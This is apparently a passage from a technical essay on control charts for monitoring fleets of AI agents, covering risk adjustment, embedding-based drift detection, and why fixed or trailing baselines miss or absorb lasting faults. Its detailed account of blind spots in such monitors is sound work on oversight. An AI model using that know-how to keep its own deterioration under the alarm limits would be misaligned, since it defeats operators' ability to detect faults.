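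People argued over this problem before control charts existed. *Analytical methodology for performance measurement* describes how critics in 1864 objected to hospital death rates that Florence Nightingale had published. Some hospitals refused patients with consumption or fevers, while city hospitals took everyone. The critics asked whether the figures accounted for how ill patients were on admission. Agents that may decline a task or hand it back to a person can affect their own failure rates in the same way.

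The usual remedy is risk adjustment. The user estimates the failure rate for each kind of task from Phase I data, adds up the failures these rates predict for today's mix, and charts the difference between the actual and predicted numbers. An unchanged fleet therefore averages zero. With 240 invoices and 160 contracts, the baseline predicts 14.4 + 41.6 = 56 failures, with a binomial sigma of 6.7. The improved fleet averages 50.4 failures, or 0.8 sigma below the prediction, so the chart moves in the right direction.

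Zwetsloot and colleagues advise splitting the Phase I data in two when a chart depends on a fitted model of this kind. The first part is for fitting the model and the second is for setting the limits, because a model's errors are smaller on the data used to fit it than on new data.

Risk adjustment works only for differences that somebody has recorded. If the invoices become harder to read and nobody records the change, the adjusted chart will make the agents look worse. A company can avoid the problem by regularly giving every agent the same fixed set of tasks or questions. It then learns how the agents do on that set, which may differ from how they do on live work.

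### Charts built from text

Fixed questions also make it possible to chart behaviour that nobody can grade as right or wrong, such as the opinions or tone in an agent's answers. Bridgeford and Helm (2025), in *Detecting Perspective Shifts in Multi-Agent Systems*, developed a method that needs only the agents' replies, with no access to their models or memories. It works as follows:

1. Ask every agent the same questions on each date, several times each, because a language model's answers vary.
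2. Convert each reply to an embedding, a long list of numbers calculated so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists.
3. Average the embeddings of repeated replies to the same question. Each agent on each date now has a table of numbers with one row per question.
4. Calculate the distance between every two tables, which is the square root of the sum of their squared differences. This covers different agents on the same date, the same agent on different dates, and every other combination.
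5. Use multidimensional scaling to give each agent on each date a few coordinates. This technique looks for positions whose distances from one another match the calculated distances as closely as possible.

An agent stays near its earlier position unless its answers change. To get a single line for the whole population, Helm and colleagues measure how much the cloud of agents on each date differs from the cloud on every other date, then apply a similar reduction to those differences. This gives each date its own position. The positions in date order form a trajectory, to which they add Shewhart limits.

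If the distances between weekly populations fit on a straight line, each week's position on that line is a number to chart. Suppose week 2 is 1 unit from week 1, and week 3 is 1 unit from week 2 and 2 units from week 1. The three weeks fit at positions 0, 1 and 2. If week 4 is 5 units from week 3 and 7 from week 1, its position is 7, and the jump is obvious on a chart. The positions 0, −1, −2 and −7 would fit equally well, so the direction of the line has no meaning in itself. A rising line could represent better answers, worse answers, or a new style of writing.

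Bridgeford and Helm tried the agent-level method on 99 simulated members of the US Congress. All of them used the same small language model, and each had access to one real member's tweets up to a given date. The simulated members answered 100 questions on public health, 25 times each, twice a year from 2018 to 2024, for a total of about 3.5 million replies. Two further sets of 100 questions covered general politics and sweets.

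On public health, the largest changes came in the two years after the start of the Covid-19 pandemic. The ranking of changes by size had a correlation of 0.51 with closeness to the middle of that period. For general politics the correlation was 0.34, which chance could explain, and for sweets it was 0.01. This comparison supports the method, since a general drift in the tweets or the embeddings should have affected all three topics. What the chart can detect also depends on the questions asked, since questions about sweets alone would not have shown anything unusual about 2020.

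To test one agent, Bridgeford and Helm pool its replies from two dates, then repeatedly divide them at random into two groups and recalculate the distance between the groups. The agent has probably changed if the real distance is larger than nearly all the random ones. In simulations with a nominal false-alarm rate of 5%, the actual rate was between 5% and 10%. For 99 unchanged agents, that would mean five to ten false alarms at each comparison. A variant that uses separate replies to build the coordinates and to run the test brings the rate close to 5% but is less sensitive.

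They also have a test for groups of agents, which needs far less computation and stayed close to the nominal rate in most simulations. It gave similar results on the congressional data but does not identify which agents changed. Neither test shows whether a change came from the model, the stored data, a tool or the environment.

Both tests also treat each answer as a reply to an isolated question. Many working agents remember earlier conversations, so the order of the questions may affect their answers. The monitoring could even change an agent that stores the test questions in its memory.

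### Scoring new data as it arrives

The population chart that Helm and colleagues published is retrospective. Multidimensional scaling calculates the positions of all dates at once, so the position of a date in March depends partly on answers from April. Repeating the calculation with new data can move the old points, and a point that was inside the limits may fall outside them. An ARL0 for such a chart would not describe what a manager sees when watching it day by day.

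Live monitoring needs a stable coordinate system. Helm and colleagues suggest two methods. The user can compute the map once from a reference period and place each new date on it using that date's distances from the reference points. For large systems, the user can recalculate the map over a limited window, then rotate and shift it to match the reference as closely as possible. Either way, the reference period becomes part of the baseline. If an agent was already misbehaving then, its behaviour helps shape the map the user later judges it by.

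Choi, Kim and Dubrawski (2026), in *Towards Universal Representation-Based Process Control*, describe a method that can score new data immediately. It scores windows, which are short stretches of a numerical series, such as two months of hourly failure rates. A pretrained model converts each window to an embedding without further training. A fixed projection then keeps the directions that respond most to basic changes, such as a shift in the mean or a trend. The user estimates how densely the reference windows fill this reduced space, and a new window gets a high score if it falls where they are sparse.

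To convert the score to a p-value, the user counts how many of n other reference windows score at least as high, adds one, and divides by n + 1. The scores don't have to be normally distributed. A repeating weekly pattern causes no alarm as long as the reference windows contain it. The p-value is valid if the reference windows and a new window from an unchanged population are exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information. Drift violates this condition, and it also makes any other fixed baseline unreliable.

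At a nominal false-alarm rate of 1%, the method detected 98.4% of the changed windows in simulated series and gave false alarms on 0.6% of the unchanged ones. The best of three standard stationarity tests detected 74%. Choi and colleagues have tried the method mainly on simulated numerical series, so its performance on agents' text is unknown. In principle, a user could replace the first step with a text embedding model.

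Each window is also evaluated separately, as on a Shewhart chart. Choi and colleagues found that CUSUM did poorly on the same task, but they applied it within single windows, without the results from earlier windows that CUSUM is designed to accumulate.

The p-values for a thousand agents could go straight into the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, but the amount of reference data limits how small they can be. With n reference windows, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so matching the false-alarm rate of three-sigma limits takes at least 370 windows. Flagging a single agent out of 1,000 at a false discovery rate of 10% takes a p-value of 0.0001 or less, and therefore at least 9,999 windows. No agent will have that much history of its own, so the company would have to pool windows from many agents, which assumes that the agents behave alike.

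## Fixed baselines when agents learn

Even an accurately estimated baseline goes out of date as the agents learn. The company's options depend on how the agents' behaviour is changing.

### How agents' behaviour moves

Some learning levels off. Agents that deal with the same suppliers every month will eventually have good notes on all of them, and their failure rate will stop falling. A fixed baseline suits such a fleet if the company can wait. Suppose the failure rate is falling from 10% to 5.5%, with the remaining gap halving every two weeks. The gap takes about 74 days to shrink to a tenth of a sigma. The company then needs another 100 days of data to estimate the new baseline to the same precision, so it has no reliable chart for almost half a year.

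Other agents never reach a final state, because they have to track things that change, such as prices or staff lists. To keep the same accuracy, they must keep changing their answers, so a chart of their answers will move even when a chart of their errors does not.

Agents can also change one another while everything around them stays the same. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had groups of 24 agents play a naming game. Randomly paired agents each chose one of ten letters, and both gained 100 points if the letters matched or lost 50 if they differed. Each agent saw only its own last five games, and its instructions did not mention a wider population. Matches were rare at first, but by about round 15 every agent in a group used the same letter, except in groups running on the oldest of the four models, which took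 longer. A chart of the share of matches would show a large shift, but an engineer looking for the cause would find no outside change.

Testing the agents one at a time would not have predicted which letter most groups would favour. In a version of the game with only the letters Q and M, agents on one model chose M 51% of the time in their first game. By their third game they chose it 56% of the time, because they reacted differently to mirror-image histories, and that was enough to move most groups towards M. Two fleets of identical agents can also settle on different conventions, so a baseline from one may not fit the other.

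A convention usually lasts once it has formed, so most of these populations settle. But groups running on Llama 3.1 that started in full agreement on the less favoured letter switched to the other one on their own. With Llama 3, a single committed agent in a population of 48 (2%) could overturn the less favoured convention.

Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, simulated the game with up to 100,000 agents, using response probabilities taken from four models. Of 44 combinations of a model and a pair of words, 42 reached agreement in every run. The other two, both with Llama 3.1, had not reached agreement after 100,000 rounds when every agent could meet every other. Giving each agent only four fixed partners led to agreement in one of the two cases. With GPT-4o, populations almost always settled on "tall" when every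 agent could meet every other, but settled on "short" in at least 94% of runs when each agent had four fixed partners. A company that changes which agents exchange messages may therefore need a new baseline, even if it doesn't change the agents themselves.

An agent's behavior can also depend on how many contacts it has. Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, told agents how many of the accounts they followed had shared a political post, then asked whether they would share it too. The probability was at most 1% when 2 of 10 accounts had shared the post, but between 20% and 94%, depending on the post, when the same proportion, 20 of 100, had. In one simulated network of 1,000 agents, a post that started with about 16 of them reached around 730. Near such a tipping point, a small difference on one day can determine whether the chart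 stays flat or jumps.

How far these results carry over is disputed. Critics argued that the naming-game findings could not be distinguished from data leakage, in which a model reproduces material about such games from its training data. Ashery and colleagues rejected this in their *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025). The dispute matters little for a control chart, since the agents' behaviour changes either way. Moltbook, a social network whose members are all AI agents, gives a stronger reason for caution. Li, Li and Zhou found in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) that its agents mostly ignored feedback and barely adapted to one another. After an early burst of growth, the average content of a day's posts hardly changed, although individual posts stayed varied and the vocabulary kept changing. A fixed baseline for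 the daily average might have worked well there.

### Alarms on improvement

Suppose the fleet's failure rate falls by 0.15 percentage points a day, or a tenth of a sigma, as the agents collect useful notes. Ignoring chance variation, the rate on day t is 0.1t sigma below the centre line. The lower CUSUM total subtracts k = 0.5 at each step, so it stays at zero through day 5 and then grows by 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and so on. From day 5 until the first alarm, the total on day n is

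0.05 × (n − 5)(n − 4).

The CUSUM is 4.5 on day 14 and 5.5 on day 15, so its chart gives an alarm on day 15, when the failure rate is 7.75%. The Shewhart chart's limit is 5.5%, and the rate falls to that only on day 30. The CUSUM chart gives an alarm about learning first because it is better at detecting small shifts.

Random variation makes both charts signal earlier. The Shewhart chart has a 50% chance of signalling within about three weeks. The CUSUM also signalled first in a simulation with noise, reported in an appendix to *GeomHerd* (2026). At equal false-alarm rates, the median delay after a steady drift began was 28 steps for a one-sided CUSUM and 49 for a Shewhart chart. *GeomHerd* presents these figures only as a sanity check on the two alarm rules.

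Repeated alarms are a bigger problem than one unnecessary investigation. If the engineer finds no fault, resets the total to zero and keeps the baseline each time, the CUSUM chart signals again on days 20, 23, 26 and 29. After five investigations that found only better work, the engineer has good reason to ignore the next alarm. If the failure rate then levels off at 5.5%, the CUSUM chart signals about every three days and the Shewhart chart signals on nearly half of all days.

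The company could avoid this by dropping the lower limit and the lower total, so that only a rise in failures triggers an alarm. This is easy to do, but it leaves the old centre line in place. The same change is not possible for a chart built from embeddings, where neither direction means "better".

### Missed deterioration

Suppose learning has cut the fleet's failure rate to 5.5%, or 22 failures a day, and then a faulty update to the shared notes returns it to 10%. At 5.5%, the standard error for 400 tasks is √(0.055 × 0.945 / 400), or 1.14 percentage points. The relapse is therefore 3.9 standard errors above the fleet's recent rate, but on the January chart the new points fall on the centre line, which is still at 10%.

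The table compares two-sided Shewhart charts with the old baseline and with one estimated after the learning.

| True failure rate | Chart with a 10% baseline | Chart with a 5.5% baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5%, after learning | Alarm on 47% of days | One alarm in about 300 days |
| 10%, after the relapse | One alarm in about 464 days | Alarm on 77% of days |
| 11.5%, worse than at the start | One alarm in about 36 days | Alarm on 95% of days |

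With the old baseline, the alarms stop when the fleet gets worse, so a manager who has spent weeks looking for their cause might conclude that someone has fixed the problem.

A CUSUM chart does no better. If the failure rate has fallen by g baseline sigmas, the upper total does not tend to rise until the rate climbs by more than g + 0.5 sigmas, so agents that have improved more can also deteriorate more before the chart reacts. Here g is 3, so the rate would have to climb by more than 5.25 percentage points, or 21 extra failures a day.

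### The outdated risk score in heart surgery

Surgeons went through the same process over a decade. The EuroSCORE uses factors such as age, other illnesses and the type of operation to estimate a heart patient's risk of dying in hospital. Hospitals can use such a score to adjust for risk. *Debate: what is the best method to monitor surgical performance?* explains that the user chooses the risk model before monitoring starts. The model then serves as a fixed baseline.

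*Dynamic Trends in Cardiac Surgery* (Hickey and colleagues, 2013) examined 317,292 operations in England and Wales between April 2001 and March 2011. In-hospital mortality fell from 4.1% to 2.8%, while the average risk predicted by the logistic EuroSCORE rose from 5.6% to 7.6%. The ratio of actual to predicted deaths fell by about half, to 0.37.

By the end of the period, the score predicted 76 deaths for every 1,000 average operations, but 28 patients died. A hospital with twice the national mortality would have had 56 deaths and still have appeared to save 20 lives. A Poisson CUSUM designed to detect a doubling of the predicted deaths would have subtracted (152 − 76)/ln 2, or 110 deaths, for every 1,000 operations, so its total would have stayed near zero. With the correct baseline of 28 deaths, it would have subtracted only 40, and its total would have risen by 16 for every 1,000 operations.

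The patients had changed as well as the surgery. Their average age rose from 64.6 to 67.2 years, and the share having only a coronary bypass fell from 67.5% to 51.2%. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) mention in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* that surgeons may have become more willing to operate on risky patients as care improved. A company does much the same when its agents have mastered invoices and it starts giving them contracts to process. Mortality also fell within age groups. According to *Cardiac surgery in older patients*, mortality among patients in their seventies fell from 5.1% to 3.0% between 2002 and 2016, while their average predicted risk rose from 7.9% to 10.6%.

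Throughout the decade, the EuroSCORE ranked patients well by risk, but the risks it predicted became too high. A company's risk adjustment could fail in the same way, correctly treating contracts as harder than invoices but predicting too many failures for both.

More sophisticated models also become outdated. Van Calster and colleagues describe models of kidney injury in US veterans' hospitals, built on 2003 data with methods ranging from logistic regression to neural networks. All of them increasingly overestimated the risk up to 2012. Acting on predictions can also make them wrong, because doctors who treat the patients flagged as high-risk prevent some of the predicted deaths. The baseline for a fleet of agents becomes outdated for the same reason when engineers fix the faults that the alarms reveal.

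Hickey, Grant and colleagues concluded in *Dynamic prediction modeling approaches for cardiac surgery* (2013) that prediction models for cardiac surgery need regular refitting or continuous updating. EuroSCORE II, a revised risk score, came out in 2012, and researchers have recently developed a EuroSCORE 3, according to *Risk Stratification in Cardiovascular Medicine for Prognostic Assessment and Therapeutic Decision‐Making*.

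### Fixed and moving limits on five agents

Helm and colleagues tested fixed limits on a simulated population of agents that they knew were all behaving normally. The simulation had five agents running on GPT-4o-mini (a small model from 2024) and a pool of 50 questions. Forty of the questions had permanent answers, while the answers to the other ten changed at random, each lasting 25 iterations on average.

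Each agent began with the answers to eight permanent questions and two changing ones, and the simulation kept the changing answers up to date. An agent could learn the rest only by asking. At every iteration it picked another agent at random, asked it five questions, usually ones it had not asked for a while, and stored the replies. To answer a question, an agent looked up its three most relevant notes, with a bonus for recent ones that halved every 14 iterations.

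Helm and colleagues reduced the population's answers at each iteration to a single position and set Shewhart limits for these positions. When they took the baseline from iterations 100 to 300, later positions drifted below the centre line and repeatedly crossed the lower limit, although the agents were only adapting to new answers. When they used the latest 200 iterations instead, the positions mostly stayed within the limits.

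The comparison shows a single trajectory, and adaptation may not account for every alarm. Agents keep most of their notes from one iteration to the next, so neighbouring positions are probably correlated. If the correlation were 0.9, 200 iterations would estimate the average only as precisely as about 11 independent ones, with a standard error of 0.3 sigma. An inaccurate centre line could then cause some of the crossings. Helm and colleagues acknowledge that their simulation does not meet the assumption of independent results from a fixed distribution.

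### Stationary agents that were failing

The same simulation included a population with static memory. These agents gave no preference to recent notes and stored a reply only if they believed they did not already know the answer. Their behaviour quickly settled and then stayed constant, as a fixed baseline requires.

Agents with and without dynamic memory were almost always right on the permanent questions. On the changing questions, the accuracy of the agents without dynamic memory fell to about 20%. An agent would get this score if it were right only about the two of the ten changing answers that the simulation updated for it. It kept repeating the other answers in its memory, which were out of date. The agents with dynamic memory did much better on these questions, but their accuracy varied more because each new answer took time to spread.

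A company that calculated its control limits after the static population had settled would have had a nearly ideal chart. The agents would have answered 40 questions correctly almost every time and the other ten a fifth of the time, so the overall failure rate would have stayed at about 16%. The chart would have shown a process in control, but the process was stationary because the agents had stopped learning.

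The two populations retrieved and stored notes differently, so the experiment does not show which difference lowered accuracy. Constant behaviour is not a bad sign in itself, since static memory worked well for permanent facts. A separate chart for questions whose answers changed, started early enough, would have shown the fall in accuracy, but somebody would have had to look up the current answers every time.

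Measures that reward constancy have the same weakness. *Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) proposes a 12-component stability index that uses the first 20 interactions as its baseline. Several components measure how closely agents keep to their earlier wording, reasoning steps or order of tool calls. Agents with static memory would do well on these, while an agent that found a better order of tool calls would lose points. The index also counts human corrections, which could reveal stale answers if people noticed them. In Rath's simulated projections, the task success rate is 87.3% for stable systems and 50.6% for drifting ones. Rath did not measure any deployed agents.

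### Conversations that degrade from the first turn

Estimating a baseline at the start of a process assumes that the start is stable. Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, built 100-turn dialogues in which a model tracks something that changes, such as the stock in several warehouses. A solver calculates the correct answer at every turn. In some dialogues the questions become harder at a set point, and the monitoring system has to detect that change. In others the difficulty stays constant, and Şenol intended these as the stable reference for setting alarm thresholds.

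Accuracy collapsed on the reference dialogues as well as on the others. The table shows average accuracy across all the dialogues. For the results in the last column, the model received a correct summary of the current state instead of the full transcript.

| Model | Turns 1–5 | Turns 6–20 | Turns 21–100 | Turns 21–100, with summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 61% | 25% | 9% | 65% |
| Llama 3 70B | 60% | 31% | 11% | 69% |
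| Gemma 3 12B | 61% | 31% | 8% | 71% |

In the dialogues where every question was easy, accuracy over turns 21 to 100 was still only 10% to 14%, compared with 82% to 86% for models that received the summary. Only the transcript had changed: it had grown longer and contained the model's own earlier mistakes. Şenol's design does not separate the effects of transcript length, the number of updates and accumulated errors.

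No choice of reference period solves this problem. GPT-4o-mini's average accuracy over the first 30 turns is about 26%, but its accuracy was falling during those turns. A baseline from the later turns would be steady, but at about 9%. Şenol tried to set thresholds that would give alarms in no more than 5% of the reference dialogues, but for accuracy, most detector settings had no such threshold.

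Measures that do not need the correct answer did not help either. Şenol had GPT-4o-mini answer each question three times and scored how similar the replies were. Accuracy fell from 61% in the first five turns to 8% in the last 20, while the similarity score rose from 0.94 to 0.98, because the model was consistently repeating a wrong account of the stock. A chart of similarity would show this drop in accuracy as a slight improvement.

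Şenol also calculated how large a drop in accuracy must be before a monitoring system can detect it. Let the system average the last W turns of m dialogues, with a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real drop. If σ₀ and σ₁ are the standard deviations of a single right-or-wrong result before and after the drop, the smallest detectable drop is

(1.645σ₀ + 0.842σ₁)/√(mW).

With W = 20 and a starting accuracy of 80%, the smallest detectable drop is 24 percentage points for one dialogue and 5 points for 18 pooled dialogues. Checking at each of 67 turns while keeping the overall false-alarm rate at 5% raises these figures to 38 and 9 points. A single conversation is therefore so short that it can reveal only a very large drop. A company that runs many agents can detect smaller drops by pooling their conversations.

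The models in this study are well behind current ones, and all the tasks have exact numerical answers. Şenol tried a stronger model, Gemma 4 31B, but it was too accurate for the study even at the hardest difficulty levels. Newer agents may decline later or more slowly on the same dialogues.

A company could allow for the decline by comparing each turn with a baseline from the same turn in earlier conversations, such as turn 20 today with turn 20 last month. The chart would then give an alarm only if the collapse came sooner or went deeper than usual.

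## Baselines that are updated over time

A company that expects its agents to learn can update the baseline as they change. It then needs a rule for what counts as normal, and that rule determines which changes the chart can detect. In the five-agent simulation by Helm and colleagues, a moving baseline removed most of the alarms that fixed limits had produced. But a moving baseline can also prevent alarms about a real fault, because the chart may come to treat the fault as normal.

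### Having a person approve the baseline

Under the most cautious rule, the baseline changes only when a person approves the change. Zwetsloot and colleagues propose this approach as Phase III maintenance. At intervals, the user compares the old estimates with recent data, using probability plots and statistical tests. If the difference is large enough to matter and the process looks stable, the user updates the limits. If the old model no longer fits at all, the user goes back to Phase I or even Phase 0. An increase in false alarms is one reason to review the baseline, but nobody has yet worked out how often to do so.

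The age of the data limits what a review can achieve. If the company re-estimates the baseline every month from the previous 30 days, the centre line always describes the fleet as it was 15 to 45 days earlier.

Zwetsloot and colleagues also recommend using only recent data that gave no alarm, but after a large improvement this makes the new baseline too high. In the fleet whose failure rate has fallen to 5.5%, nearly half of the days give an alarm on the old chart. If the user leaves those days out, the rest average about 25 failures, so the new baseline would be 6.3% instead of 5.5%. Before leaving them out, the user should find out why the alarms came, and keep the days if the cause was learning.

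Reviews can change other parts of a monitoring system besides its limits. Zwetsloot and colleagues describe a system that uses vibrations to monitor escalators. Its owner expects to revise it as new escalators open and maintenance policies change, and false alarms have already led to changes in how the system selects its data.

### Self-starting charts

After a new model release, a company may not want to wait 100 days for a baseline. Self-starting charts, which Hawkins proposed in 1987, begin monitoring after a few points and treat all earlier results as the baseline. Quesenberry (1993), in *On Properties of Q-Charts for Variables*, studied a version that allows for how little the user knows at first. For the r-th result X, it plots

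Q = Φ⁻¹(G(√((r − 1)/r) × (X − X̄)/S)).

Here X̄ and S are the mean and standard deviation of the r − 1 earlier results. G is the distribution function of Student's t with r − 2 degrees of freedom, and Φ⁻¹ converts the resulting probability to a standard normal value. If the process is stable and normal, the Q values from the third point on are independent and standard normal, so the usual limits of ±3 apply.

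Suppose today's result is two standard deviations above the average so far. After three days of data, Q is only 1.2, because three days give only a rough estimate of the true mean and spread. After ten days it is 1.7, and after 100 it is close to 2.

False alarms therefore stay at the planned rate from the start, but early changes are hard to detect. Quesenberry simulated a one-sigma shift after different numbers of stable points and counted how often each chart gave an alarm within the next 30 points. The CUSUM used k = 0.75 and h = 3.34. With no shift, each chart gave a false alarm in about 4% of runs.

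| Stable points before the shift | Three-sigma limits | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 13% |
| 10 | 8% | 27% |
| 20 | 12% | 49% |
| 40 | 18% | 72% |
| 100 | 30% | 89% |
| Baseline known | 50% | 98% |

The chart misses early shifts partly because it adds the shifted results to its own baseline. If a shift comes after ten stable days, then 30 days later three quarters of the data in the average come from after the shift, and new results differ from the average by only a quarter of the shift. Mixing old and new results also raises S, which makes Q even smaller. When a two-sigma shift came after five stable points, the three-sigma limits detected it in only 4.2% of runs, no more often than they gave a signal in runs without a shift.

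With ten stable points, the CUSUM detected 27% of one-sigma shifts when the user knew neither the mean nor sigma, 47% when the user knew only sigma, and 80% when the user knew only the mean. For failure rates, the binomial formula gives sigma from a rough estimate of the mean, but knowing sigma helps less than knowing the mean.

Zwetsloot and colleagues warn that self-starting charts rest on strict assumptions that users may be unable to verify, and that the charts' later performance depends on the early estimates. They cite advice to go back and do a proper Phase I analysis once enough data are available.

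### Trailing windows

A trailing window uses the last w points as the baseline and drops the oldest point each time a new one arrives. The chart gives an alarm when the new point differs from the window's mean by more than L times the window's standard deviation.

False alarms are more frequent than with a known baseline. If the data are normal and independent, the new point has variance σ² and the window's mean has variance σ²/w, so their difference has variance σ²(w + 1)/w. The user divides by a standard deviation estimated from w points, which gives a t distribution with w − 1 degrees of freedom instead of a normal one. The probability of a false alarm, as Helm and colleagues derive it, is therefore

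P(|t| > L√(w/(w + 1))).

For w = 30 and L = 3, the threshold is 3 × √(30/31) = 2.95. A t variable with 29 degrees of freedom exceeds this in absolute value with probability 0.0062, so about one point in 161 gives a false alarm, instead of one in 370.

| Window | False alarms with L = 3 | L needed for 0.27% |
|---|---|---|
| 7 points | 3.1% | 5.2 |
| 30 points | 0.62% | 3.3 |
| 200 points | 0.31% | 3.05 |

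The false alarms also cluster. Neighbouring windows share nearly all their points, so a window that happens to have a small standard deviation is followed by others like it.

The user can calculate sigma for the fleet from the window's average failure rate, using the binomial formula. Only the centre line is then an estimate, and the false alarm rate with a 30-day window falls to about 0.32%. The method of calculating sigma matters even more when the fleet is changing.

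### How a lasting shift disappears

Suppose every result from some day onward is higher by δ, and the fleet is otherwise unchanged. After w such days, the window contains only shifted results. Its mean and today's result are both higher by δ, so the shift does not change the difference between them. It does not change the window's standard deviation either, because adding a constant to every value leaves their spread the same. The chart divides the difference by the standard deviation, so it gives an alarm exactly when it would have without the shift.

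This proof doesn't assume that the data are normally distributed or independent. It applies to any chart that depends only on the differences between today's result and the results in the window, whatever the size of δ. For example, if agents start failing 30% of their tasks and nobody acts within 30 days, the baseline from a 30-day window becomes a 30% failure rate.

The chart stops showing most of the shift well before then. When j of the w points in the window come from after the shift, the gap between the new level and the window's mean has shrunk to δ(1 − j/w). The mixture of two levels also adds about δ²j(w − j)/(w(w − 1)) to the window's variance. The table shows both effects for a three-sigma shift and a 30-day window, leaving out chance variation.

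| Shifted days in the window | Gap, in true sigmas | Window's standard deviation | Gap as the chart measures it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 1 | 2.9 | 1.14 | 2.54 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 1.51 | 1.65 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 1.75 | 1.14 |
| 20 | 1.0 | 1.75 | 0.57 |
| 30 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |

Helm and colleagues' approximation for a step shift includes the shrinking gap but keeps the window's standard deviation at its original value, which makes the chart look more sensitive than it is. After ten days, their formula gives a gap of 2.0 instead of the correct 1.14. Their conclusion that the shift is undetectable after w steps does not depend on the approximation.

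A CUSUM does better, because it keeps what it has accumulated while the shift was entering the window. But it has little time to accumulate anything. After a one-sigma shift, the average gap is 1 on the first day, 29/30 on the second and 28/30 on the third. The CUSUM subtracts k = 0.5 each day, so its total rises only for the first 15 days:

0.5 + (0.5 − 1/30) + (0.5 − 2/30) + … + (0.5 − 14/30) = 4.0.

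The alarm requires a total above 5. If the user also estimates sigma from the window, the inflated standard deviation cuts the total to about 3.3. Chance variation will carry some totals past 5, but a typical one-sigma shift enters the baseline without an alarm. A CUSUM with a known, fixed baseline detects the same shift in about ten days. With sigma known, the window would need to be about 40 days long for the average total to reach 5. A shift of half a sigma or less adds nothing on average at any window length.

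### How far the baseline lags behind learning

When the fleet changes gradually, a trailing window is always out of date. Let the level change by b a day, without chance variation. The w days before today lie on average (w + 1)/2 days in the past, so the gap between today's level and the window's mean is

b(w + 1)/2.

For the fleet whose failure rate falls by 0.15 percentage points (0.1 sigma) a day, a baseline averaged over the previous 30 days is 2.3 points (1.55 sigma) above the current rate.

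The drift also spreads out the values inside the window. The standard deviation of w equally spaced values is b√(w(w + 1)/12). Dividing the gap by it gives

√(3(w + 1)/w),

which is 1.76 for w = 30. The rate of drift b has cancelled out. Without chance variation, the gap is 1.76 window standard deviations whether the fleet changes slowly or quickly, so it never reaches a three-sigma limit. Chance variation makes the typical gap smaller still.

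| Drift per day | Gap, in true sigmas | Gap, in window standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 sigma | 0.8 | 0.71 |
| 0.1 sigma | 1.6 | 1.16 |
| 0.5 sigma | 7.8 | 1.72 |
| 1 sigma | 15.5 | 1.75 |

These figures apply once the drift has lasted for the whole window. When the drift begins, the window still contains stable results, so a fast drift may well cause an alarm in its first few days. But an engineer who misses that alarm may not get another, even if the fleet deteriorates by one sigma every day.

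When sigma is calculated from the binomial formula, the drift no longer inflates the limits. A drift of half a sigma a day then keeps the points far outside the limits, which the company wants if the agents are getting worse. But the fleet that learns at a tenth of a sigma a day will also fall below its lower limit on about 8% of days.

A CUSUM makes this worse. With a gap of 1.55 sigma and k = 0.5, its lower total grows by 1.05 a day, and the chart gives an alarm about every five days. If sigma is taken from the window, the alarms still come about every eight days. The moving CUSUM can miss a lasting one-sigma fault and still give regular alarms about steady improvement.

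A shorter window reduces the lag, but it causes more false alarms and includes real shifts in the baseline sooner. A self-starting chart has a long lag because its baseline includes all past results. After 100 days of steady learning, its average is about 50 days out of date.

### Leaving a gap before today

Health departments use trailing windows to look for disease outbreaks in daily counts of clinic visits. Outbreaks often build up over several days, so the most recent days may already contain the start of one. The C2 method, from a US system called EARS, therefore leaves the two days before the current one out of its baseline.

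*Comparison of statistical algorithms for daily syndromic surveillance aberration detection* gives the formulas for C1, C2 and C3. C1 compares the count on day t with the counts from the previous seven days, t − 1 to t − 7, while C2 uses days t − 3 to t − 9. Each method calculates the mean and standard deviation of its seven days and gives an alarm when the count on day t is more than three standard deviations above the mean. The C2 value is the number of standard deviations by which the count exceeds the mean. C3 adds up the amounts by which the last three C2 values exceed 1, and gives an alarm when the sum is more than 2. C1 and C2 are Shewhart charts with a moving baseline, although the C stands for CUSUM.

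With the gap, a sudden lasting shift stays fully visible for three days instead of one, and the baseline takes nine days instead of seven to absorb it. But the baseline also lags further behind. Under steady drift, C1 compares today's level with the level four days ago, and C2 compares it with the level six days ago.

Seven days are also too few to estimate a standard deviation well. For normal data, the t formula gives a false alarm for an increase on 1.5% of days, or about once in 65 days, compared with once in 741 days if the baseline were known. Real counts are less regular. *Enhancing Time-Series Detection Algorithms for Automated Biosurveillance* (Tokars, Burkom and colleagues, 2009) found that at military clinics with four to six relevant visits a day, C2 needed a limit of 3.9 standard deviations to give alarms on 1% of days, compared with 3.4 for normal data.

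Tokars and colleagues added artificial cases to real records from more than 600 clinics and emergency departments, and adjusted each version of C2 to give alarms on 1% of days. The table shows the share of artificial increases that each version detected, using a minimum standard deviation of 1.

| Baseline | Military clinics | Emergency departments |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 52% | 50% |
| 14 days | 59% | 59% |
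| 28 days | 62% | 63% |
| 28 days, weekdays and weekends separate | 77% | 61% |

The longer baselines helped because they gave a steadier standard deviation, but they did not predict the average any better. Separating weekdays from weekends improved results for the military clinics, which see few patients at weekends. It slightly worsened them for the emergency departments, where all days are similar and the separation only meant that the baseline used older data. A fleet whose workload follows office hours resembles the clinics. However, each artificial increase lasted one day, so the test did not measure the main drawbacks of a moving baseline, which are that it absorbs lasting shifts and lags behind gradual ones.

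*Syndromic Surveillance Using Veterinary Laboratory Data* used a longer gap of ten days with a 50-day baseline. It also automatically filtered possible outbreaks out of the data to keep them out of the baseline. This filtering slows the absorption of large shifts, because the chart keeps correcting the points that would move its centre line. It does not slow the absorption of changes too small to trigger an alarm. After a large, permanent improvement, it would also cause repeated alarms, as a fixed baseline does.

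### The best level so far

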